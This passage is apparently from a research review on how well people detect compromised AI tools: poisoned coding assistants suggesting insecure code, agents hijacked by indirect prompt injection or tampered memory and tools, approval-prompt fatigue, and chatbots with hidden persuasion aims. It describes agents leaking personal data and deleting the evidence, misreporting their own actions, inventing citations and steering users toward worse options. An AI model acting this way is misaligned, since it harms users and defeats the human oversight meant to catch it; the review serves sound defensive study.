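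Participants had three tasks. In the encryption task, they had to store social security numbers safely. The assistant suggested a fixed key written into the code instead of a fresh random one, and an encryption mode called ECB, which reveals patterns because it turns identical blocks of data into identical blocks of ciphertext. In the SQL task, participants had to fetch student records from a database. The suggested code pasted the user's text straight into the database command, so an attacker could add commands of their own (SQL injection). In the DNS task, participants had to look up a website's numerical address, and the suggested code created a similar weakness in a command to the operating system.

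The table shows how many participants wrote vulnerable code, and how many of those had accepted the planted suggestion.

| Flaw | Generation: vulnerable | Generation: accepted | Completion: vulnerable | Completion: accepted | No tool: vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 10 of 10 | 9 | 8 of 10 | 4 | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 | 8 | 3 of 10 | 3 | 1 of 9 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 9 | 8 of 10 | 3 | 9 of 10 |
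| Command injection (DNS task) | 7 of 10 | 7 | 5 of 10 | 3 | 2 of 10 |

One person without a tool did not finish the encryption task. Across all four flaws, the code was vulnerable in 85% of cases in the generation group, 60% in the completion group and 42% in the group with no tool. Oh and colleagues found that the difference between the groups was statistically significant, but their test does not seem to account for each person contributing several results. The rates for single flaws are imprecise. A rate of 9 out of 10, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 98%.

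These results seem to contradict the survey, in which people said they trusted completion tools more. In the laboratory, participants accepted 83% of the planted flaws from the generation tool and only 33% from the completion tool. This is probably mainly because the tools became useful at different points. Most of the generation group asked the assistant first and built on its answer, while most of the completion group began with a web search. The completion tool suggested nothing when participants pasted in a complete example from a website, so some of them never saw the poisoned suggestion. The 33% therefore understates how often people would accept one they did see.

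Expertise in security made no consistent difference. With the generation tool, experts accepted 11 of 16 planted flaws and other developers 22 of 24. With the completion tool, experts accepted 9 of 16 and the others 4 of 24. Each group had only four experts, so both gaps could be due to individual differences. None of the eight experts with a poisoned tool used a secure key. One had chosen a safe encryption mode, ran into an unrelated error, and accepted the tool's suggestion of ECB, an unsafe mode, while trying to fix it. Oh and colleagues note that their experts' knowledge varied and that some were unfamiliar with the cryptographic issues in the study.

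Even some of the successes are doubtful. One expert tried to prevent command injection with a filter that rejected only two special characters. The study counted this as secure, but an attacker could use other characters.

### How much of the insecurity came from the poisoning

The group with no tool gives a rough baseline. The generation group's rate of vulnerable solutions was 50 to 69 percentage points higher for the two encryption flaws and command injection, but no different for SQL injection. All nine of the generation group's solutions that were vulnerable to SQL injection got the flaw from the assistant, but nine of the ten people without a tool made the same kind of mistake. Averaged over the four flaws, about half of the generation group's vulnerable solutions would probably have been vulnerable anyway.

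The people without a tool did better for reasons other than greater care. Four of them followed the same web page, whose example happened to use a random key and a secure mode. In the DNS task, eight used a function that is safe by default and did not consider the option that makes it dangerous. One participant avoided SQL injection by accident, after changing the code several times to remove errors.

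The study had no group that used the same assistant without the poisoning. The difference between the generation group and the group with no tool therefore combines the effect of the poisoning with the effect of using an assistant. This difference overstates the harm from the poisoning if the clean model would also have suggested fixed keys, and understates it if the clean model would have suggested good code.

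### Did developers miss the flaws, or never look?

A reminder might help developers who never look for security flaws, but those who look and cannot recognise a flaw need training or a better tool. Oh and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they had noticed the vulnerabilities, and reported individual answers but not how many people noticed, so the evidence is indirect.

Most of the evidence suggests that participants never checked the code for security problems. People in the generation group typically gave the assistant a short description, skimmed its code to see whether the logic made sense, and submitted it once it produced the right output. Four of the ten were not confident that they understood what they had submitted. Most of the security experts already knew about problems such as SQL injection when the interviewers raised them, yet three of the four experts with the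 generation tool had accepted the suggestion that made SQL injection possible. Several blamed a lack of time. Participants also used SQL regularly at work and felt relatively confident about the SQL task, so ignorance is a weak explanation for their mistakes on it.

With encryption, by contrast, many participants would probably have missed the weak mode even if they had looked for it. In the survey's quiz, fewer than one in five people found the encryption flaw, even though they were told there was one. Most of the experts in the laboratory were unfamiliar with secure cryptographic practice.

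Some participants also had concerns but gave up on addressing them. One security expert recognised the problem with the assistant's fixed key and tried to generate a random one, but ran into errors. Because time was short, the expert went back to the fixed key and submitted vulnerable code.

Two later experiments on password storage help to separate the explanations. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) gave a programming task to 80 freelance developers and told some of them to store passwords securely. This instruction significantly improved the results, and being told to use an AI assistant did not weaken the effect. This fits the idea that people neglect security unless asked for it. However, the participants used ordinary assistants, and some of the improvement may have come from asking them for secure code, which a poisoned assistant might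 not provide.

In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelance developers a manipulated assistant that resembled ChatGPT but recommended MD5, an outdated method that does not protect passwords well. Some participants received warnings about insecure AI suggestions. Of those, 32% still accepted a weak suggestion because they believed, often confidently, that it was secure. Even after a warning, then, a substantial minority could not tell secure code from insecure code.

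The professionals seem to have accepted the SQL flaw mainly because they did not check the code. For encryption, a lack of knowledge was probably at least as important.

### Assistants that nobody poisoned

Studies of unpoisoned assistants could show how much harm they do on their own, but the results conflict. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave five security-related tasks to 47 people, mostly students. The 33 people with an AI assistant were less likely than the 14 without one to write secure solutions for encryption (21% against 43%), signing a message (3% against 21%), restricting file access (12% against 29%) and adding a record to a database (36% against 50%). The fifth task, in C, gave mixed results. People with the assistant were also more likely to believe their code was secure.

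The evidence for harm is weaker than it looks from these figures. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, the overall difference in security was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.056$). Perry and colleagues report in the text that 36% of people with the assistant and 7% of those without it wrote code that allowed SQL injection, but their table of results appears to give 21% for the second group. If 21% is correct, the gap could easily be due to chance.

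*Lost at C* (2022) describes the first randomised trial of how coding assistants affect code security. In that trial, 58 students wrote a shopping list program in C, and the rate of security bugs was at most 10% higher among those with an assistant, according to *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026). The same paper summarises a study of Copilot with 25 participants, in which the assistant improved security on a harder problem and made no difference on an easier one.

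Jost and colleagues then ran a larger experiment. They asked 159 developers to build part of a website with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. On a security scale from 0 to 5, the average score was 2.1 with the free version, 2.3 with the paid version and 1.8 without AI. These differences were not statistically significant. About 19% of participants with AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 40% of those without it, but AI made almost no difference to some other flaws.

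*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) studied 44 professionals, who each completed one task with Copilot and another without it. Copilot doubled the success rate on the harder task, from 45% to 91%, but had no significant effect on security. None of the solutions was fully secure. Participants knew that the researchers would assess security, but only two deliberately raised it with Copilot. Across both tasks, participants disagreed only 11 times that their solution was secure. Copilot had no significant effect on these judgements, so the overconfidence that Perry and colleagues associated with AI may be common among developers generally.

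The differences between these studies make more sense if developers mostly pass on what their assistant gives them. Perry and colleagues tested a 2022 model that often pasted users' text directly into database commands, and found that 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from anything the model had written. Gemini seems to have been better at password storage than many of the people using it, so their code improved. On this view, a poisoned assistant gives bad advice on a few tasks that an attacker has chosen. Better assistants could make such an attack more effective, because developers who rarely see a bad suggestion have less reason to check the next one.

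The comparison also supports the idea that developers seldom think about security unprompted. Without AI, 90% of participants in the poisoning study wrote code that allowed SQL injection, compared with 21% in the study by Jost and colleagues and 7% or 21% in the study by Perry and colleagues. Participants in the last two studies knew that their tasks involved security. The tasks and participants also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

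### Do people review AI-written code more carefully?

Reviewing code has become a larger part of a developer's work since coding assistants became common, and developers may be more careful with code that they know an AI wrote. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. The researchers had inserted several faults into each file and labelled some passages as AI-generated, although people had written all of the code.

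Participants spent longer looking at code when it carried the label, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, hardly changed. Twenty of the 32 participants said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria.

Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many faults people found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked at faulty code for longer found more bugs, but people can also look longer because they are confused. A label may lose its effect in a workplace where nearly all code carries it.

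Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, studied how developers handle AI-written code. They interviewed 15 professional engineers about security, then watched 14 of them complete a programming task with Gemini. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first request, even though they had just discussed it. Two found security problems that the task had not mentioned. One saw that the AI's code let any user change anybody else's profile, and the other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained. The other 12 either did not check for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

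One of the 12 participants said that the same result would not have been good enough at work. Remarks like this suggest that these detection rates may not apply directly to commercial software, which often goes through further review and testing. But the interview had also prompted participants to think about security, which most developers are not prompted to do before they start a task.

### Can an AI reviewer help?

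An AI reviewer may know about flaws that the developer does not. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained to criticise code, using bugs that people had inserted. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT found many more inserted bugs than human contractors, although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. The contractors knew Python but sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge that the code required. Contractors working with an AI critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

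An AI review seems to help experts less. In the experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed code from scratch, with a ChatGPT review as a starting point, or with an ideal review that identified all the important problems. According to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), experts who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they neither saved time nor became more confident. The AI's comments also changed where they looked, which could help an attacker if the comments drew attention away from the planted flaw to harmless details.

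An AI reviewer's success depends heavily on the kind of flaw. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed small functions with one planted bug each. It found all five textbook errors in every run, but detection ranged from 0% to 100% for bugs that required knowledge of a particular field to spot. All five reviews of one function raised the same irrelevant concern and declared the code correct. The four flaws in the poisoning study are well known, so a current AI reviewer would probably catch most of them, but an attacker who expected such a review could plant a more specialised flaw.

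Developers can also ask the assistant to check its own work. Mousavi and colleagues went back to participants' conversations with Copilot and asked it to improve the code according to good security practice. It fixed 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption protocol, but only 42% of cases where the code did not check that it was connected to the right server. It never addressed three other missing protections.

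Copilot was not poisoned in that test. A poisoned assistant may be less likely to correct a flaw that it was trained to produce, especially if the trigger is still in the code. It is still worth asking, because one participant in the study by Oh and colleagues got safer code from the poisoned assistant by asking repeatedly. A model from another supplier would be a more independent reviewer, although both suppliers may have trained on the same poisoned projects.

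False alarms could still make developers ignore an AI reviewer. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) said of automated checks that "if they're not good enough, you stop reading them". The rarity of attacks matters less here than in a search for backdoored models. Most insecure code that the AI reviewer finds will be accidental, but developers need to fix it whether or not somebody planted it.

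## People who delegate work to a compromised agent

People who delegate a whole task to an AI agent often see only the finished result or a brief request to approve the next step, whereas a developer with a poisoned coding assistant can read each suggestion before using it. Organisations still rely heavily on people to check agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation. But in the largest study of people working with compromised agents, participants who saw only a general disclaimer sensed a problem in fewer than one task in ten.

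### How tampering turns an agent against its user

An agent consists of a language model connected to sources of information, a memory and tools such as an email account. The model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page or document as text, and it may follow an instruction in that text as if the user had written it. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions where the agent will read them, which doesn't require access to the model.

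Li and colleagues built nine scenarios for their study of 303 people. The first five in the table involve tampering with what the agent reads, the next three with its memory, and the last with a tool it uses.

| Task | Tampering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Invisible text in a job advert | "University" becomes "Universität" |
| Choose a job candidate | Hidden layer in one CV | The agent exaggerates that person's qualifications |
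| Assess a depression questionnaire | Hidden text in the patient's form | A dangerously high score for someone not severely depressed |
| Assess a candidate's code | Misleading comment in the code | A wrong verdict on its quality |
| Answer a question from the web | Instructions on a web page | The agent stops searching and invents citations |
| Recommend a software package | False guide among the agent's reference documents | A malicious package with a plausible name |
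| Book a health appointment, then a flight | Details from the first task leak into the second | The flight booking mentions the user's heart surgery |
| Answer email | Instructions in one message | The agent sends out personal data and deletes the evidence |
| Compare ride prices | Altered description of one company's tool | The agent adds $10 to a competitor's price |

Phishing also works through deceptive text, but a phishing email arrives uninvited, and the recipient can check the sender, inspect the link or do nothing. A compromised agent's output comes from a tool the user chose, responds to the user's own request and usually looks like what the user wanted. The deceptive text is in a document the user may never open. Doing nothing may not help either, since the email agent sent the data before anyone could object. Advice to distrust unexpected messages is therefore of little use here.

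### What 303 people noticed

The participants used AI more than most people do. About 87% used it frequently or every day, 89% had a degree, and 39% worked in IT or another technical job. Each played a role in three scenarios, such as a project manager choosing a candidate, and the session took about 40 minutes. In trial runs with the same underlying model, GPT-4o, the attacks worked 98.9% of the time, so nearly every participant should have encountered a successful attack in every task.

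Li and colleagues compared three kinds of security notice. The first group saw one disclaimer at the start. The second saw a small icon and warning beside every response from the agent. The third saw an alert when the agent produced something suspicious and had to acknowledge it before continuing.

| Notice | People | Tasks | Sensed a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 183 | 549 | 47 (8.6%) |
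| Reminder beside every response | 60 | 180 | 36 (20.0%) |
| Interrupting alert | 60 | 180 | 45 (25.0%) |

The paper gives only percentages and group sizes, and the counts in the table follow from them. It gives two sets of group sizes, and only the one used here fits the other results. For instance, it reports that 61.7% of the detections under the disclaimer came from people who relied on their own judgement, which is 29 out of 47. The counts also show that 8.6% is a share of tasks, although the paper describes it as a share of participants.

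The paper reports that random assignment produced balanced groups, but the groups had 183, 60 and 60 people, which would almost never happen if each person had an equal chance of being put in any group. The researchers may have deliberately put more people in the first group, which would do no harm, or they may have recruited the groups at different times. If they recruited at different times, differences between the participants could explain some of the apparent effect of the notices.

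It is also unclear how many of the 47 detections were real, because "Unsure" counted as sensing a problem and the study had no clean tasks to measure the false-alarm rate. The stricter measure is less affected because it required people to describe what the attack did. With the disclaimer, they did so in 15 of 549 tasks (2.7%).

The questionnaire may have revealed the attacks too early. In the paper's sample questionnaire for the cover letter task, participants first say whether they noticed anything unusual. Two questions later, they learn that one letter contained manipulated content and rate how serious this is. The paper says that participants answered the questions about anomalies after all the tasks, but it also describes some of these answers as measurements taken during the tasks. If participants filled in each questionnaire straight after its task, they knew about tampering before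 starting the second task, and the 8.6% would overstate how much unsuspecting users notice.

### Reminders, alerts and the cost of checking

Both stronger notices worked better than the disclaimer, which only 24% of the people shown it remembered. The five-point gap between the reminder and the alert could easily be due to chance. The alert did help people explain what was wrong. They correctly described the attack in 17.2% of tasks, compared with 2.7% under the disclaimer, with the reminder in between. However, an alert next to a suspicious output also shows people where to look, and perhaps what to write afterwards.

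The alert's effect depended on how easily people could check the output. It raised detection from 6% to 40% for the cover letters, where an odd spelling was visible on the page, and from 10% to 50% for the web search, where a reader could look up a citation. Detection rose only from 8% to 15% for the ride prices and from 9% to 15% for email. To discover the false price, a user would have had to get a quote from the other company. The email agent had deleted both the malicious message and its own reply, leaving little to check.

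Only about 20 people saw the alert in each scenario, so each of these rates is imprecise. But the two easy tasks combined had 18 detections in 40 attempts and the two hard ones had 6 in 40, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt people and also make checking easy. This seems right, and it suggests that an alert about a ride price should show the competitor's own quote beside the agent's.

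These results probably overstate how well the alerts work. Every task contained an attack, so an alert about suspicious output was never a false alarm. A real detector would also flag harmless output, and people would learn to dismiss its alerts. Even in this study, some people who missed the attacks said the alerts had increased their trust in the system, because they took the warnings as evidence that somebody was looking after security.

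### Why participants missed the attacks

Li and colleagues identify six patterns in what participants said about their decisions. The most common is "task-focused tunneling", in which people concentrate on the task and have no attention left for security. "Partial verification" means checking the first few results and trusting the rest. In "utility override", people see a risk but accept it because the agent is so useful. In "transparency preference", people take a security warning as a sign that the product is trustworthy.

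In the last two patterns, trust grows with experience. People showing "algorithmic adherence" assume that an agent that performs well must also be safe. In "vigilance degradation", they check less after a run of good results. One teacher had believed that AI output needed checking two or three times, "but this was just fine".

Li and colleagues argue that the patterns reinforce each other, so that people check a useful agent less and eventually defer to it completely. They support this with quotations from different people, but they did not follow anyone's behaviour over time and do not report how many participants showed each pattern. The patterns are sensible hypotheses, and some have better support elsewhere, but this study does not show which one causes the most missed attacks.

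More confident participants were no better at noticing problems in this study. Before the tasks, 96% had at least moderate confidence that they could identify problems in AI output. Those with high confidence sensed a problem in 8.0% of tasks, and those with lower confidence in 8.9% ($p = 0.92$). Since nearly everyone was fairly confident, the study could have missed a modest relationship, but it gives no reason to rely on people who say they would notice.

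The evidence on trust is harder to interpret. People sensed a problem 7% of the time when they trusted the output during a task and 23% of the time when they did not. Li and colleagues treat low trust as part of a protective "security mindset", but noticing something odd also lowers trust. Measuring trust before the tasks avoids this difficulty, but the paper's two analyses of that measure give different results. The 85 people who sensed at least one problem started with slightly lower trust than the others, yet a comparison by task found no difference.

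### Do experts do worse?

The paper also claims that technical professionals are more susceptible than other users, which it calls the "Expert's Paradox". It suggests that experts judge the quality of an agent's work and take the integrity of the process for granted. Professionals did have lower detection rates under all three notices.

| Notice | Technical professionals | Other users |
|---|---|---|
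| Disclaimer | 14 of 207 tasks (6.8%) | 33 of 342 (9.6%) |
| Reminder | 16 of 87 (18.4%) | 20 of 93 (21.5%) |
| Alert | 14 of 63 (22.2%) | 31 of 117 (26.5%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Combining them puts the professionals about 3 percentage points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 point ahead to 7 points behind. This interval is too narrow, because it treats three tasks by the same person as independent.

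The most striking figures come from the two coding scenarios. For the malicious package, these were 0.0% of professionals and 8.1% of other users. For the misleading code comment, they were 9.1% and 13.5%. These percentages fit groups of about 22 professionals and 37 others. If those sizes are right, three people account for the whole difference in the package scenario, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 29% of the time.

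The comparison has two further weaknesses. Li and colleagues preferred people with relevant backgrounds for the set of coding and medical scenarios, so professionals may have had different tasks from everyone else. "Professional" also seems to mean anyone with an IT or technical job, since the study counts 119 professionals and the sample included 119 people with such jobs. If so, a nurse who reviewed the depression questionnaire would count as a general user.

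People with a master's degree or doctorate sensed problems in 4.6% of tasks, compared with 10.7% for everyone else ($p = 0.003$), which is better evidence for the paradox. But education is a poor measure of expertise, the test again appears to treat each task as independent, and the comparison was one of ten.

Other studies do not support the paradox. Security experts who used a poisoned coding assistant did not do consistently better or worse than other developers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues found that beginners in Python fixed 17% of an agent's hidden coding errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The trend was statistically significant, but the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Together, the studies suggest that expertise helps people who examine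 the relevant part of the work, but that experts often don't examine it.

### Automation bias

Psychologists described much of this behaviour long before AI agents existed. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a highly reliable computer aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and some followed its advice even when the instruments contradicted it.

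A related problem is complacency, which means monitoring a system less because it has been reliable. Dissanayake and colleagues trace this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She pointed out that automating routine work leaves people to supervise the machine with less of the practice they need to take over when it fails.

Both ideas apply to compromised agents, but the early research mostly concerned aids that failed by accident. An attacker can make an agent work perfectly until a chosen moment and make it hide what it did. Checking less after 50 good results is sensible if failures are random, but it makes the user an easy target if an attacker chooses when the agent fails.

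### Checking an agent's finished work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 participants each supervised a coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a deliberate error that passed the automatic checks, although the researchers presented these errors as ordinary bugs. Participants knew from the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed just 28 of 71 hidden errors (39%). After most misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

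In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the automatic tests, but much of it could not have revealed the error. For example, one program ignored refunds when adding up a customer's charges. Running the supplied example again would not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would. Participants produced evidence of the error in 35 cases and recognised what it meant in 30 of those. The main difficulty was therefore thinking of the right test, which suggests that telling people only to check carefully would achieve little.

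Seeing the agent fail helped only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the evidence is weak, but it is consistent with a single success being enough to restore trust. Participants also improved from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. By then they knew the agent's code could contain hidden errors, which most users have no particular reason to suspect.

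People can miss an agent's errors even when they have a record of its steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues tested such records in three studies of 12 people each. In the first, one participant believed an agent's claim that it had put three items in an online shopping basket, although the basket contained two. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A compromised agent could exploit this by giving a reasonable account of something it did not do.

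Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people overseeing agents that used manipulative websites. According to a later summary by Hossain and colleagues, the overseers helped to avoid the manipulation, but their attention narrowed and their mental effort increased.

### Approval prompts

Many agents ask for permission before they do anything with outside consequences. This gives the user a chance to stop an attack, but the request often leaves out the information needed to recognise one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file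 name are fine, but the request does not describe the file's contents.

Eighty volunteers each used one of four approval screens (20 per screen) and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions. Including harmless actions makes it possible to calculate $d'$, which measures how well people told harmful actions from harmless ones (0 is guessing).

| Approval screen | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | $d'$ | Median time |
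|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16 s |
| With exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23 s |
| With the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 39 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33 s |

More information helped people reject harmful actions but slowed them down. The last screen contained no more facts than the log, but it stated the combined effect in a sentence, for instance that the file came from full invoices and would go to the auditor. This seemed to help further, though the adjusted difference was 8 points, with an interval from 20 points better to 4 points worse. People did equally badly with both screens when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, approving 7 out of 30 harmful actions with each.

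These participants only reviewed requests, half of which were harmful. Developers who use a coding agent see permission prompts constantly, and nearly all are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test closer to those conditions. A research firm hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it would measure. Once in each session, the firm replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

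This result fits the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. The commands were meant to be obvious, so most testers probably did not read them properly. However, their own files were not at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. The decline over a session is also less certain than it looks, because people who go through 50 prompts may differ from those who see only a few.

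Anthropic makes Claude Code, a coding agent, and published the test to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, and missed only six that the testers stopped. Anthropic doesn't report how often either one blocked harmless commands in the experiment, so the comparison covers only their ability to catch dangerous ones. Even so, such a wide gap on plainly dangerous commands is strong evidence against relying on prompts alone.

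In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these requests are harmless, so the approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Anthropic contrasts this rate with the 39% of proposed plans that users reject, but people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without having checked it for danger.

Interviews and complaints provide better evidence that people stop reading approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking permission, often to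 avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code the file contains.

Setting rules in advance would reduce the number of prompts, but people seem to write rules that are too permissive. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants used an agent that tried to do more than its task required. Those who reviewed actions as they came up allowed 96 of 238 excessive actions (40%). In an analysis of the first 94 eligible participants, the share of excessive actions blocked was 25 percentage points lower among those who wrote their own policies than among those who reviewed each action. The policy writers also approved 67% of the excessive actions that still reached them as prompts, but this rate is not directly comparable with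 the 40% because their policies had already filtered out other actions.

### What users report about their agents

Users' reports cover a much wider range of situations than experiments can, but they include only the failures that somebody noticed. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues used an AI model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 4,367 that described an agent departing from what its user expected. In about 10% of the failures described, the agent misreported its own actions, such as by claiming to have updated a file it had not touched. The posts mostly concern ordinary malfunctions, not attacks, but a user whose agent often misreports its work by accident has little reason to suspect tampering when it happens again.

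The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of 23 kinds of failure. The more serious users considered a kind of failure, the harder they expected it to be to notice ($\rho = -0.61$). Bypassing a security control was among the failures they considered both serious and hard to spot. The ratings measure users' expectations rather than actual detection rates, and each person rated only five kinds.

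People's memories are an unreliable guide to how often failures happen. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 people for an example at the start of their study, only 36 described a specific failure of the kind being studied. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of it said they had experienced it. Only one of 14 people said that an agent had exposed their private information. Such leaks may be rare, but the email agent studied by Li and colleagues deleted the evidence of its own leak, so a user of that agent would probably also have reported no leak.

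## People advised by a chatbot with a hidden aim

A user could, in principle, discover that a compromised agent has sent out a private file or added $10 to a fare. A chatbot that only gives advice leaves less evidence. If the operator has instructed it to favour one product, the user sees a sensible recommendation with reasons and then makes the decision personally. In an experiment with 2,012 shoppers, fewer than one in four noticed any bias when a chatbot pushed certain products. Other studies suggest that people who do notice often follow the advice anyway.

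### Why steering leaves little to notice

A chatbot can steer people without saying anything false. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, built a bookshop assistant and told it to promote one of two novels by Haruki Murakami without lying. The assistant told a customer who liked fantasy and crime that the other novel, in which cats talk, was closer to their taste, but recommended the realistic one it was promoting as a "refreshing contrast". It recommended the same book as a perfect match to another customer, who liked character-driven stories. Almost any taste can be presented as a reason to buy either book, so neither customer had much to object to.

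The bias would be obvious to someone who could compare many conversations. Suppose a neutral adviser would recommend a certain brand of headphones in 20% of conversations and a biased one in 60%. A user who thinks there is a 1% chance of bias and then gets that recommendation should raise the estimate only to about 3%. An investigator who started 20 new conversations would expect about four such recommendations if the adviser were neutral and 12 if it were biased. But most people buy headphones once, so they can't make this comparison.

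The limit of acceptable persuasion is also hard to define. Google DeepMind (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest, from harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick them. An adviser with a hidden aim can mix the two, and a user who checks its facts may find them all correct.

### Three advisers and 233 people

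Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether a chatbot with a hidden aim could make people prefer options that were clearly worse for them. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version had instructions to serve the user. The second had a hidden objective to promote one particular bad option. The third had the same objective and a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. All three had information about the participant's personality.

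Each participant considered three financial or three emotional decisions on behalf of an imaginary person, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to deal with criticism at work. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers designed to be the best. The bad financial options included a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist and one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the budget. The bad emotional options were avoidance, venting and self-blame. Participants read and rated all four options, talked to the adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

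The table shows how much the hidden objective raised the odds that a participant rated the promoted option above the best one, and how many participants called the adviser helpful. The helpfulness figures come from Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), a summary of the version that PNAS published in September 2026. The counts follow from the percentages and add up to 233.

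| Adviser | Financial: odds of preferring the promoted option | Financial: called it helpful | Emotional: odds of preferring the promoted option | Emotional: called it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 97.5% (39 of 40) | 1 | 87.2% (34 of 39) |
| Hidden objective | 5.2 times | 86.8% (33 of 38) | 5.5 times | 86.5% (32 of 37) |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 8.0 times | 78.9% (30 of 38) | 5.7 times | 75.6% (31 of 41) |

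Multiplying the odds by five would raise the share of people who hold a preference from 10% to 36%, or from 30% to 68%. According to Nonalgorithmic, preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. The list of tactics made no clear difference, which suggests that an operator needs no expertise in manipulation.

These participants had an advantage over most users, because they saw all the options before the adviser said anything. But the study also made steering easier, because the products were imaginary and unbranded, so nobody could look them up, and nobody stood to lose money. Preferences also moved somewhat in the wrong direction after conversations with the neutral adviser, which Sabour and colleagues suggest may be due to biases in the underlying model. Comparing the advisers accounts for this shift, but comparing only the ratings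 before and after a conversation would have exaggerated the effect of the hidden objective.

### Does a helpfulness rating measure detection?

Most participants called the advisers with a hidden objective helpful, but this does not show whether they noticed the objective. People can find an adviser helpful and still think it is biased, as when a car salesman explains the differences between two engines to a customer who knows which car the salesman wants to sell. People can also call an adviser unhelpful because it was repetitive or gave poor reasons, without suspecting that someone had given it a hidden aim.

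Judging by the ratings, some people probably sensed that something was wrong when making financial decisions. For these decisions, 17% of people with either biased adviser did not call it helpful, compared with 2.5% of those with the neutral adviser, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For emotional decisions, the gap was only about 6 points, which could easily be chance.

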